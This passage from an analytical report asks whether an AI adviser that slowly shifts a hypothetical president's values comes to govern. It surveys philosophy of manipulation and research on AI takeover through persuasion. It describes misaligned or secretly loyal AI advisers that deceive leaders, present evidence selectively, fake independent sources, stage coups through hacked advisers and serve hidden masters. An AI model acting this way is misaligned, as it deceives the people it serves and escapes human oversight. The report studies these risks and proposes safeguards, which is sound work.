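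The case for saying that the AI governs is much stronger with the adjusting adviser. A misaligned AI that set out to change her values would behave this way, but Yaffe thought an influence could track a result without anyone intending it, and gave the example of a robotic tutor. Training might similarly produce an adviser that kept correcting her without consciously aiming to. Garnett's theory is harder to apply to such an adviser because it concerns subjection to someone's will. If the lean were an accident of training and the adviser intended nothing, she might not be subject to anyone's will, even though her values had moved by 26 points.

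Pereboom doubts that adjustment is what matters. Nahmias suggested that people excuse Plum in Case 1 because they assume the neuroscientists would have increased the dose if he had been less selfish. Pereboom replied with a case in which their equipment could produce only fifteen units of selfishness, which they had correctly calculated would be enough. He still thinks Plum is not responsible. A developer who had correctly calculated that a fixed pull of 2% would be enough to get the surveillance law signed would be in the same position. It would then be more natural to say that the developer governed than that the AI did.

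De Marco and Cyr raise another difficulty for theories like Yaffe's. If the psychologists died immediately after changing Sally's values, they could no longer correct her, but she would seem just as unfree. Similarly, if someone switched off the AI adviser at the end of the president's eighth year and she won another term, she might still sign the bill with her weight on liberty at 44. One could still doubt that her values were her own, but it would be strange to say that an AI that had been switched off was governing the country.

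The abstract of *Beyond History*, crediting Mele, adds that full autonomy also depends on how a person keeps her values. If the ruler kept hers through years of briefings from other people, they would be more plausibly her own than they were while the adviser was still reinforcing them.

### Sour grapes

A person's values can change in a troubling way even without a manipulator. In the fable, a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used it to illustrate adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they think they can have. In the title chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983), he raised these preferences as a problem for utilitarians. If satisfying wants is all that matters, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

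Something similar could happen to a president with no AI adviser. Suppose cheap cameras spread everywhere and privacy becomes almost impossible to protect. Over the years, the president comes to think privacy was never worth much, without noticing that her view has changed. If we hold her fixed and vary the price of cameras, policy changes with the price. Nobody would say the cameras govern the country, so passing the source test can't be enough to make something a ruler.

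An AI adviser might affect her in much the same way. If it never offered her the option of passing no surveillance law, because parliament had always rejected it, she might gradually stop wanting that option. Her preference would then be adaptive, and the adviser would be more like the cameras than the dean who had Beth brainwashed. She might have lost some control over her values without the adviser gaining it.

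Elster approved of adjusting to circumstances through character planning, in which a person recognises her limits and deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never properly explained how this differs from forming adaptive preferences. The difference can't just be that adaptive preferences form unconsciously, because hunger and the desire for sleep do too. Colburn proposes instead that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person must be unaware of what causes them. The fox, for example, could hardly go on calling the grapes sour once he understood why he had started. The president learned in her sixth year where her concern for security had come from, and she kept it. On Colburn's account that counts in her favour, unless the adviser had also shaped how she responded to learning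 this.

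## The view that control is shared or has no single holder

In her eighth year, the invented president has the last word on every bill, but her AI adviser has shaped the values behind her decisions. People who say that she still governs and people who say that the AI does can agree on these facts and disagree about which of them amounts to governing. Others think that neither does on its own, so the question of whether the human or the AI governs may have no answer here. One reason is that ruling consists of several powers, which need not all belong to the same person or machine. A separate reason is that the president wants different things in her eighth year than she did on her first day, and it isn't obvious which version of her counts as "the human".

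### The right to decide and the capacity to govern

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) distinguishes two powers that people often confuse: *auctoritas*, the right to decide, and *potestas*, the capacity to govern, which depends on processing information. Chinese emperors had the right to decide, but none could observe the whole empire or read every report, so they relied on officials to do it for them. In Niu's "chancellor trap", the capacity to govern builds up among these officials while the right to decide stays with the ruler. An official can then govern without seizing the throne, by controlling what the emperor is able to check.

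Niu illustrates this with three cases. In 207 BC, Zhao Gao, chancellor of the Qin dynasty, was planning a revolt and wanted to know which officials would obey him. He brought the emperor a deer and called it a horse. The emperor laughed, asked whether the chancellor was mistaken, and asked the officials around him. Some kept quiet, some said it was a horse and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer, and from then on the officials were terrified of him. He had gained control over whether they would tell the emperor the truth. Nothing in the story suggests that the emperor's values changed, or that he came to believe the deer was a horse, but he could no longer expect honest reports.

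After a rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors needed to send orders to their generals faster than the civil service could manage, so they turned to palace eunuchs. These Commissioners for Privy Affairs started as messengers and gradually gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others. They didn't always need to falsify anything. Niu imagines a famine report that arrives only after the emperor has approved a military campaign. The commissioners controlled the order in which he learned things without changing his values, so he might care about famine as much as ever.

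In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself. The paperwork was too much for one man, so a body of secretaries took over the reading and attached a slip with a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve a reply or write a different one, and he did both in red ink. Approving a reply took a moment, but rejecting it meant working out the answer from the beginning. According to the dynasty's official history, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed. Writing the first drafts gave them this influence because he was short of time. His values need not have changed, and his information may have been accurate.

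The president's situation is different because her values did change. But her adviser has the same powers, choosing her briefings as the commissioners chose reports and drafting her statements as the secretaries drafted replies. Those powers can lead to such a change, since an emperor who never reads about famines may eventually care less about the hungry. Niu draws a similar comparison with AI systems that search an archive before they answer. Such a system selects the few documents that best match the question by a mathematical measure, and the user doesn't see the rest.

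The cases show that one party can hold the right to decide while another has the capacity to govern. Niu goes further and concludes that effective control moves to the intermediaries, which is close to saying that the AI governs. The Ming case doesn't establish that much. Secretaries who knew their emperor well would have drafted the replies he wanted, and he would have approved everything because they were following him. A historian could look for a draft that went against the emperor's known wishes and see whether he changed it. Disagreements also reveal who holds which power in other governments, for example when a president and a parliament want different budgets. This method fails for the invented president because her adviser changes her wishes until they have little left to disagree about.

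A more accurate description of her eighth year would treat each power separately. She signs the decisions and can dismiss people, while the adviser chooses the news and writes the first draft. Control is shared in that sense, but if the adviser's bias arose by accident in training, it may be that nobody holds the power to shape her values.

### Why a quiet record says little about who governs

Niu also looked for signs of the trap in ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. Niu used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, to measure how visible such failures were in each country, and a United Nations index to measure how far each government had moved its services online. On the index's usual scale of 0 to 1, a rise of 0.1 in a country's score went with a fall of about ten percentage points in the likelihood that the database listed any incident there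 the following year. The estimate is imprecise. If there were no real link, chance would produce one at least this strong between 5% and 10% of the time. A second test gave a result in the same direction, but it could use only six of the countries. In places where the database listed any incidents, the index did not predict their rate.

Niu suggests that digital administrations may absorb failures before the public hears of them. They may also make fewer mistakes, and Niu accepts that the data can't separate the two explanations, because a government would have the same clean record whether it hid its failures or had none. Niu points out that Australia and the Netherlands both scored very highly for digital government while automated systems were wrongly pursuing welfare recipients. These cases show that a clean record can hide serious harm, but not how often it does.

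Even a perfect list of AI failures would be weak evidence about who controls a state. The database covers AI incidents in general, including those at private companies, and a government can run a faulty system while remaining in charge of it. The invented president's adviser might also never fail in a way a journalist could report.

### Earlier and later selves

Even if we knew exactly which powers the president held in her eighth year, we could still ask whether her present wishes or her first-day wishes should count as hers. In *Later selves and moral principles*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) gave a reason to think that such questions may have no further answer. He compared a person's survival to a nation's. It may be unclear whether the English nation survived the Norman Conquest, but once we know how far its people and political system continued, "There is nothing left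 to know." Parfit thought that a person's survival likewise consists in continuities of body and mind. The links that matter most are psychological, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. These links vary in number and strength, and where they are weak he was willing to speak of an earlier and a later self.

By that standard the president hasn't changed very much. She remembers her campaign, and one of her values has moved by 26 points. Parfit's example of a great break was the pleasure-seeking Italian youth who became St Francis. Calling her a different person would be an exaggeration, but the argument requires only that the president at 70 points and the president at 44 disagree, with nobody who has authority over both to settle it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that a rational person gives priority to the values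 she now accepts, because she can't give equal weight to values she now thinks worthless. So on her first day the president may disregard her future opinion of surveillance, and in her eighth year she may disregard her old one, unless she comes to see the change as a corruption. Asking which values she would prefer to have doesn't settle the disagreement, because such higher-order preferences often shift along with the ordinary ones, as Pettigrew (2018) observes in *Choosing for Changing Selves*.

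Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist of the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in a few years. He wants to give the land to the peasants but fears his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thought she could reasonably feel that she had obligations to two different people, and that the older man couldn't release her from her promise to the younger one.

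The president might similarly have made her chief of staff promise to switch the adviser off if her weight on liberty ever fell below 50, whatever she said at the time. In her fifth year it falls below 50, and she orders him to leave the adviser on. In another of Parfit's examples, a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order to the contrary, then tells them to retreat. Parfit says they should retreat, which suggests that the chief of staff should obey the president's later order. Unlike the Russian's wife, who can be loyal to a man who no longer exists, a chief of staff works for whoever holds the office now. Parfit makes an exception when something clouds a person's judgement, as when an addict begs for cigarettes, but it is disputed whether the adviser has clouded the president's.

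### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew treats a person as something like a corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. He thinks she should rely on her present beliefs about the facts, but judge each outcome by a weighted average of how these selves value it.

The surveillance bill shows how this would work. It reduces liberty exactly as much as it increases security, so its value to someone who gives liberty a weight of *w* is (100 − *w*) − *w*, or 100 − 2*w*. That is −40 for the first-day president and +11.4 for the president at the end of her eighth year, whose exact weight is 44.3. If she gives her first-day self a share *a* of the decision and her present self the rest, the bill is worth

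−40*a* + 11.4(1 − *a*) = 11.4 − 51.4*a*

She should sign the bill if *a* is below about 22% and veto it if *a* is higher. If she counted every monthly self since she took office equally, her average weight on liberty would be about 53, and she would narrowly veto the bill.

The method turns a dispute about which president is the real one into a dispute about how much weight each should get, but it doesn't set the weights. Pettigrew thinks rationality places few limits on them, and suggests that a person give more weight to selves with whom she shares memories, beliefs and values. He also thinks a present self who has justly benefited from a past self's sacrifices has a moral obligation to give that self's preferences some weight. In his example, Blandine wanted to be in a band and spent her youth studying and practising music instead of seeing friends. She then lost interest in music and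 wanted to study physics, and her earlier work helped her win a university place. On his view, she should therefore give some weight to what her younger self wanted.

The president may owe something to her past self, who defended privacy when it was unpopular and won office on that record. But Pettigrew doesn't count a loss as a sacrifice if the person accepted it to get something in return. If she defended privacy so she could one day veto bills like this one, he would call that an investment, and the obligation would lapse.

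A more serious difficulty is that the present self sets the weights. After eight years of the adviser's briefings, the president might sincerely decide that her first-day self deserves 5%. If she favours selves who share her values, her first-day self will lose influence as the adviser moves her further from it. Pettigrew's list of considerations, which he says is incomplete, doesn't include whether someone else instilled a self's values. His proposal is therefore a partial answer. It shows that she can make a reasoned choice without deferring entirely to one self, but an adviser could influence that choice too. An adviser trying to serve her would face the same conflict, and in some cases no policy may satisfy both her earlier and later preferences.

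### Whether shared control weakens responsibility

Critics can object that if nobody in particular governs, nobody has to answer for what the government does. The president could blame the adviser's briefings, and the developer could point to the president's signature. Niu describes a similar incentive in ordinary offices, where an official who wrongly overrides an AI system takes all the blame, while one who follows it can plead that it was usually reliable.

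A ruler could also offer the excuse that an earlier self made the decision. Parfit considered a man who says that only his past self robbed the bank this morning. Others could more plausibly reply that he did it himself, because he has changed so little since then. Parfit did accept that responsibility can fade over a lifetime. He imagined a Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses at ninety that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty, and thought the man might no longer deserve punishment. The president couldn't use this defence for the surveillance law, because the weight she gives liberty falls by less than six points between signing it in her fifth year and the end of her eighth.

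Control can also be shared without dividing the blame. On Frankfurt's reasoning about the two light switches, the president and a developer who built the lean into her adviser could both be fully responsible for the law. If the lean was an accident that nobody could have foreseen, the view that control is shared leaves a gap in responsibility, but so does the view that the AI governs, since punishing an AI system would achieve little.

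### Whether degrees of control can guide intervention

The objection about intervention is harder to answer. A court deciding whether to suspend the adviser needs a yes or a no, and knowing that the president's first-day values now count for 50% or 14% would not give it one. With a real president, the court couldn't even get that figure, because nobody knows how to measure the share.

Defenders can reply that the law often sets a fixed cutoff for a gradual change. Parfit thought that many countries stop prosecuting old crimes after a fixed number of years partly because the connections between a criminal and his later self fade. The rule is workable even though no criminal becomes a new person on the day the limit expires. Similarly, a parliament could require a yearly outside review of the adviser without first deciding in which month the president stopped governing.

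People who hold this view can add that intervention can be partial, and that separating the powers of government shows where to start. Niu proposes that AI systems keep a record of the documents they found but left out, which would limit the power the Tang commissioners had. Requiring officials to inspect the evidence or write down their reasons before approving an important proposal would limit the power of the first draft. A written case against each recommendation would make it easier to tell a ruler something unwelcome. These measures would slow the government down, as Niu concedes, but they would be worth considering whether the president governs, the AI governs or they share control.

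This is a good reply as long as there is time for partial measures and the president accepts them. She would probably have welcomed all of them in her first week. By her sixth year, when she thanked the engineer and kept the adviser, she might think they waste time and ask parliament to repeal them. Defenders of the shared view therefore have a strong reason to want such rules passed early, in a law she can't repeal alone.

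## The view that persuading those in power is a route to AI takeover

Suppose the invented president's adviser leans towards a weight of 40 on liberty because it has a goal of its own, such as getting more computing power, and a government that puts security first will build more data centres and scrutinise them less. Writers on AI risk usually imagine a takeover by a misaligned system that hides its goals until it is strong enough to seize control by force or hacking. Some of them think an AI could instead gain a state's power by changing the minds of the people who hold it. It would not have to disobey any orders, and the president, parliament and courts could all stay in place.

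### Persuasion as a tool for gaining power

The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes mentioned the idea almost in passing in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), an essay mainly about a world in which AI became very persuasive before it could plan far ahead. She thought that once an AI could plan better than people, the main worry should be that it would seek power, and that manipulation would be "just one tool" it might use.

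One of the systems she imagined closely resembles the president's adviser. It is an assistant that gives correct and relevant answers on everyday matters, where its users can tell whether it is right. They therefore start to consult it on questions where they can't tell, expect it to know more than their friends, and read the news in its summaries. Barnes gave a 30% chance that developers could build such an assistant at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, though she called her numbers "very made-up". The assistant's influence wouldn't need to be permanent, as long as it could persuade people to trust it above other sources and to come back before the effect wore off, as a president would for a briefing every morning.

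Barnes also doubted that there were many easy ways to manipulate people, since humans evolved among other humans who tried to manipulate them. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. But she thought that political persuaders had always lacked time with each individual, and that an AI someone talked to every day might influence them more like an opinionated spouse. She guessed that persuasion, considered separately from other alignment failures, was about a tenth as great a threat as they were. Her estimates are now five years old, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI has since beaten expert human persuaders in written conversations.

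### A share of the future instead of a gamble

An AI might also try to change people's values instead of seizing power. Grace (2024), in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, imagined an AI that is more eloquent than most people, can't take over the world, and has an unusual value, such as a liking for red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could pretend to have ordinary values and bet on becoming all-powerful later. Or it could promote its values now by designing a logo, making videos, spreading slang or, if it talked to billions of people a day, taking its values for granted in what it told them. Grace thought that for many such AIs the second approach was far more likely to change anything.

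Suppose an attempt at total takeover succeeds with probability *p* and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails, while persuasion reliably gets it a share *s* of what it wants. If the AI values a share in proportion to its size, persuasion is better whenever *s* is greater than *p*. By the end of the president's eighth year, the adviser has moved her 86% of the way towards 40. On this one question, a plot to seize power would need a better than 86% chance of success to be worth more to the adviser.

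This calculation overstates the value of persuasion, because the president will leave office. Her successor may have other values and choose another adviser, whereas an AI that had seized the state might keep it. Grace accepted that an agent with a small share of influence risks losing it eventually, but replied that it also has some chance of ending up with everything. Persuasion is also less attractive to an AI with an all-or-nothing goal. If a partial share were worth nothing to it, it would try to seize the state however poor the odds.

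Grace limited her argument to cases where superficial changes are enough, meaning changes in what people want as a means to something else or because of their circumstances. She acknowledged that people's deepest values may stay the same throughout history. Many of the changes she described would therefore count in this report as changes in preferences. Such a change might be enough for an AI that needed only a particular bill signed.

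Grace expected AIs that promoted their values in this way to be much more visible than AIs that lay in wait. That is less reassuring when the audience is one head of state, because the public can't see a president's briefings. She also doubted that the result would always be bad. If an AI made people's symbols slightly more pleasing to itself and people still enjoyed talking to each other, both sides might gain. A reader replied that this depends on how "grabby" the AI's values are. An AI that is content with plenty of stripes could coexist with people who have other aims, but one that wants everybody to spend all their time making stripes could not.

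### How an adviser could win over a politician

Cody Rushing, another AI safety researcher, describes in more detail how this might work inside a government in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026). He considers AIs that do every remote job better than people and make AI research a hundred times faster. He assumes that they are trying hard to convince people of particular falsehoods, that they might collude, and that nobody has taken precautions. In his example, an AI wants a busy politician to believe that a longtime aide is secretly undermining him.

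The AI starts by being useful. The politician once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and his state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. His approval ratings collapsed, and the AI spent hours helping him recover. He learned to listen when it disagreed with him. Rushing thinks people are wrong to picture AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch, because believing the AI will usually be in their interest.

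Once the politician trusts the AI, checking its claims seldom seems worth the time. It has told him many surprising things that were true, and the claim about the aide looks just like them. If he asks for the evidence on the other side, it gives him the weakest counterarguments. Because the AI needs to lie only occasionally, he would have to be suspicious all the time to catch it.

Other people don't correct him, because the AI influences them as well. His chief of staff remarks that the aide has hardly been at work. A think tank report finds that the aide's foreign policy advice has been consistently poor. Constituents write in to demand action on the issue the aide told him to ignore. The AI influenced all of these seemingly independent sources. Rushing considered whether a rival AI might expose the lie, but doubted that it would necessarily want to or be able to.

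Rushing thinks leaders who respond by distrusting AI would lose out to those who trust it, because distrust would slow them down. AI companies already face a similar pressure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) argues that competition is driving these companies to delegate review, and eventually decisions, to AI agents. It cites a report from Anthropic that sessions with its AI spend around 80% of their time waiting for a human.

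The pressure on a president is probably weaker, because she faces voters every few years rather than competitors every week, and her staff can check a sample of her adviser's claims. Suppose the adviser makes 1,000 factual claims a month, one of which is a lie, and her staff thoroughly check 50 of them at random. They have a 5% chance of catching the lie in a given month, but an over 99% chance of catching at least one lie in eight years. A single proven lie might end her trust in the adviser. Rushing's argument is therefore more convincing for one lie at a crucial moment than for a long campaign of lying. But he also suspects that an AI would often not need to lie, because it could emphasise some evidence and ignore the rest. Her staff could then check every claim and find no errors.

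### Whether this is persuasion or deference

A commenter on Rushing's post thought he had misidentified the danger. The commenter compared AI advisers to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their field or have political biases. Politicians trust these people too much or too little, and democracies have survived. The commenter expected AI to be much worse only if events became so hard to follow that leaders had to defer to their advisers on a massive scale. The danger would then come from the AI's competence, and its persuasiveness would hardly matter.

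Rushing agreed that the AI might not need to be especially good at persuasion, because much of its influence would come from its record of success and its control over what people saw. But he didn't accept that it would be like a human adviser. In his view, human advisers have done limited harm because they found it hard to influence many decision-makers, and because leaders still mostly judged for themselves whether the advice was true and what the adviser stood to gain. An AI that was both an executive assistant and an expert, and that summarised the leader's documents and conversations, would weaken both safeguards.

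The reader had also asked what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of that human advisers could not. Rushing had no particular guess, but thought many decisions might together be catastrophic even if no single one was. The reader then conceded that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to AIs as capable as Rushing had in mind on every question of strategy, but still wouldn't call that persuasion.

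The dispute matters here because deferring to an AI can leave a ruler's values unchanged. A president who defers signs the surveillance bill because her adviser recommends it, while her own weight on liberty stays at 70. With a different adviser, she may veto the next bill, whereas a president whose weight has fallen to 44 will probably go on signing. An AI with its own goals would also have less reason to change the values of a ruler who already followed all its recommendations. If the reader is right about what makes such AIs dangerous, one could take over a state without changing its ruler's values.

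### From a false belief to changed values

Rushing's politician hasn't changed his values either. He still wants loyal staff, and he turns against the aide because he falsely believes the aide is disloyal. If he learned the truth, he would presumably want the aide back.

Changing what the politician cares about would be harder. Rushing says that people's beliefs are influenced by whether a claim fits their identity, but he expects that an AI could usually frame its claims to avoid threatening that identity. This is plausible for gossip about an aide, but less so for a lifelong commitment to privacy. The AI would also have to change more than what the politician says. As Barnes noted, people profess some beliefs mainly to show which group they belong to, and these are probably easier to change but have less effect on what people do.

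A false belief could still start a change in values. Suppose the aide was the only person in the office who regularly argued for civil liberties. Once the aide is gone, the politician rarely hears the case for them and after some years may care about them less, even if the AI has never mentioned the subject.

An AI with long-term goals might think that changing a ruler's values is worth the wait. A ruler it had deceived would always be a risk to it, because she might discover the truth. The hypothetical president, by contrast, kept her AI adviser after the engineer exposed its bias, because her values had already changed.

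### An AI with a goal, an accident of training, or a hidden human

If a president's values have shifted toward those of her AI adviser, the adviser may have intended it. AI companies classify this danger differently. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists "decision sabotage within major governments" among the ways a misaligned model might do harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) puts harmful manipulation under misuse, separate from misalignment, which suggests that the concern there is people using AI to manipulate others.

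Training could also produce the lean without any human or AI intending it. Barnes warned that developers who train AI on simple customer feedback may end up with sycophantic systems. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a related effect in eight leading models from different laboratories. When a model reported to a chief executive, its business recommendations tilted towards that person's own interests, although nobody had told it to do so. This bias favours the boss, so it wouldn't pull a president away from her own wishes, but it shows that a model can favour someone's interests without instructions. Calling an accidental change in a ruler's values a takeover stretches the meaning of the word, because the adviser has no plan for the power it gains and wouldn't use the president's new concern for security to get anything else.

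In a third case, the AI secretly works for another person. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, compares such a system to a human spy, because it appears to serve an institution while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one. He could replace his staff with obedient AI systems, then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass this loyalty on to the next, until governments and armies were using AI systems that secretly served him.

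Most of Forethought's scenarios involve force or hacking, but advice plays a part in some. A secretly loyal system could mislead its principal's opponents on technical and strategic questions. In another scenario, most of a country's military personnel use the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. To stage a coup, a few officers hack into it and have it tell all its users at once that the coup has broad support and has in effect already succeeded. This doesn't require changing anybody's values, since an officer devoted to the constitution may stand aside because he thinks resistance is hopeless.

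A secretly loyal AI adviser could also slowly change a president's values. If the head of the company that built it wanted surveillance contracts, he could make it lean towards 40, and the weight she gives liberty would fall as before. The company head would then be ruling through the AI. The source test would give the same result as for an AI with its own goal, because it shows that policy follows the adviser's lean but not whose purpose the lean serves.

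An investigator would have more clues if a human were behind the AI's scheming. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* (2026) points out that someone who tampers with an AI's training may leave traces in the data or logs, and that the threat of punishment can deter people but not a training process. An AI could plausibly have been made to serve only a fairly small number of people, whereas a goal that arose by accident could be almost anything. But a loyalty to one person could also arise by accident. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), users found in July 2025 that Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, xAI, said this was unintended.

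A human ally would make the AI more powerful, since he could use his money, connections and office to help it. His interests would also limit what it did. He presumably wants himself and his family to survive, so a truly loyal AI would not pursue a plan that killed everyone.

But he might be wrong about the AI's loyalty. Forethought warns that people could stage a coup with an AI that was deceiving them, and that the AI might later seize power for itself. Even if the AI is loyal, his values may change. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* asks whether a loyal AI should then serve him as he was when he created it or as he is now. If he gets his news and advice from the same system, it may be changing his values as well as the president's, which makes it unclear whether he is still ruling through it.

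## The view that rulers' values are hard to change

Sceptics think that rulers' values hardly change. If they are right, an AI would have little chance of winning a state by persuading its ruler. The weight the hypothetical president gives to liberty would stay near 70 whatever values her AI adviser favoured, and there would be no reason to ask who governs in her eighth year.

### Why people are hard to fool

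Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who studies how people decide whom to trust, made the general case in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He argues from evolution that communication lasts only if listeners gain from it on average, because listeners who were regularly misled would have evolved to stop listening. Chimpanzees mostly ignore a human who points to help them find something. Humans depend on one another for information almost all the time, and Mercier thinks they can do this safely because they also evolved ways of checking what they hear, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance.

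People compare a claim with what they already believe, and usually ignore it if it clashes. A good argument can still persuade them, and so can a speaker they trust to know the subject and to have no reason to mislead them. Advertising and propaganda rarely offer good arguments or a trusted speaker, so they work mostly on people who were already inclined to agree. Mercier says that false news is at most 3% of what circulates on social networks, and that most of its readers hold extreme views which it confirms. Wearing people down doesn't make them easier to persuade, because tired people tend to stop changing their minds. In the Korean War, captors starved and beat prisoners and made them study communism, but by Mercier's account the few who professed to convert did so to end the mistreatment.

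Much of this doesn't carry over to a president and her AI adviser. She consults it every day, it can argue at length, it has often been right, and it seems to have nothing to gain, so it passes Mercier's own tests for trust. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) argues that people discount what salesmen and politicians tell them partly because they can see what these people want, whereas an AI has no commission to earn or election to win. This is a hypothesis, not an experimental result. Maynard allows that people learned much of their wariness, as they did with advertising, and might learn to be wary of AI too.

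Mercier expects attention to be the main limit on AI persuasion, since most people won't read even a brilliant argument. But he concedes that a philosopher like Peter Singer would persuade many more of his readers if he could talk to each of them. He also mentions an experiment in which canvassers talked to people at home about transgender rights for 20 minutes, with a small but noticeable effect on their attitudes. He thinks many repeated conversations like these could explain large changes in public opinion, but he doubts that anyone could hold them with millions of people. An AI adviser to a president faces neither limit, because it has only one person to persuade and already has her attention.

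He adds that people check a claim less carefully when being wrong would do them little harm. For example, a president who is wrong about surveillance will probably not be the person the police hold by mistake.

### How stable adults' values are

Psychologists measure the stability of values by asking the same people the same questions years apart. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020 and asked them seven times about nine values, including security, power and self-direction. For each value they calculated a rank-order correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same rank and 0 if people's earlier ranks don't predict their later ones. The correlation averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys and 0.44 over the whole twelve years.

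Those figures are probably low in large part because people answer short questionnaires a little differently each time. If people's values were really changing that fast, surveys three years apart should have shown a clearly lower correlation than surveys one year apart, but the two were almost the same. If the noise was about the same in every survey, dividing 0.44 by 0.53 roughly cancels it. The result, 0.83, is an estimate of how well people's underlying values kept their order over the last eleven years.

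Two further findings support the sceptics. The Dutch values changed most among the youngest adults, and few heads of government are young. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, a study of 2,875 Australian adults over two years, found that the values people considered more important tended to be more stable. The president takes office caring about liberty more than twice as much as security, so liberty should be among the last values to shift. But the least stable value in the Dutch survey was power, at 0.38 over twelve years, and one might expect high office to affect that value most.

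A rank-order correlation can also miss a change completely if everyone changes in the same direction. The three presidents who started at 50, 70 and 90 and used the adviser that leans to 40 are still in the same order after eight years, so the correlation is 1, although all three now sign the surveillance bill. Something similar happens in real data. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) followed 270 people in their twenties for eight years. The correlations were high, at 0.69 for the first four years and 0.77 for the next four, but power and a group of values that includes security and tradition became more important on average.

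A shift like the three presidents' would show up in averages, but averages also change without any adviser. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues used two German surveys covering 18 and 26 years and found that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than in youth. The group of values that includes security again became more important with age, although the larger survey measured it with questions about marriage and children. The president might therefore have come to value security somewhat more even without an adviser.

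All these surveys ended by 2020, so none of the people in them had an AI adviser. They are good evidence that values are stable under the ordinary mix of influences, which push people in different directions, but they don't show what would happen to someone steadily pushed in one direction.

### What is different about rulers

People who reach high office have spent decades among lobbyists, donors and opponents who wanted to change their minds, and those who gave way easily probably didn't get far. Power may make them more stubborn still. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies in which people with more power took less advice, apparently because they were more confident in their own judgement. In one study, 208 people about to start business degrees rated their own power at work, and their colleagues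 rated how readily they took advice.

The research concerned factual judgements by people far less powerful than a president. Even if the findings apply to her, ignoring advice protects her mainly against recommendations, because she could overrule her adviser every week and still know only about the events it chose to report. Confidence might make her easier to influence if the adviser let her believe that each change was her own idea.

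Rulers also have rivals who gain by exposing anyone with influence over them. When South Korea's president cited Gemini, opposition politicians put their own questions to it and publicised the answers. Such scrutiny helps guard against crude influence. It is weaker in a dictatorship, where the ruler may have jailed his rivals and surrounded himself with loyal subordinates who avoid giving him bad news. Even in a democracy, rivals call a president somebody's puppet whatever she does, so she has some reason to ignore them. A change of half a point a month would also give them little evidence to cite.

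Argument also leaves a ruler's interests unchanged. If the president's voters care about privacy, or her coalition partner would leave over the surveillance bill, she has reason to veto it whatever she thinks of it. This is a strong reason to expect her policy to stay the same, but it doesn't show that her values are hard to change. She would veto the bill at 44 for the same reason as at 70, and the change in her values might become visible only in her last term, when she no longer needed the votes.

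### Whether extraordinary persuasion exists

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, doubts that anyone has ever been extraordinarily persuasive. He notes that famous politicians rose to power only once or twice and may just have been the right person at the right time. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to work, and salespeople succeed largely by finding the right customers and trying often. He also compares skills by how much room they leave for improvement. A perfect player of noughts and crosses is barely better than a decent one, while a chess champion can beat almost everyone. He suspects that persuasion leaves only modest room, because people are unpredictable and resist when they sense hostility.

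If he is right, an AI might be little better at persuasion than a gifted human. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary in Science, similarly says that AI can be "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive". But the invented adviser only has to move the president slightly each month, which takes no extraordinary skill, and its advantage over a gifted human is its access to her. One reader accepted Gietelink Oldenziel's argument for mass audiences but not for individuals, partly because so much information about each person is available online.

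Another sceptical argument is that people learn to resist persuasion. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay, recounts a friend's view that society can't be hacked from one minute to the next, as software can, because people notice strange events, adapt to new tricks and push back. The essay replies that Lenin and Hitler took over countries anyway, and that an AI could back many ambitious people and concentrate on those who made progress. This is a plausible route to power, but it largely doesn't involve changing rulers' values, because the AI would be choosing people who already suited it. The essay also predicts that the heads of AI companies will be easier to win over than most people, because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and people are biased towards things they helped to create.

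Some evidence suggests that people can adapt quickly. Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans for *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They found that a short warning that AI can be set up to persuade, and may present information selectively, roughly halved the AI's effect on political attitudes. Telling people which way the AI would argue made no significant further difference.

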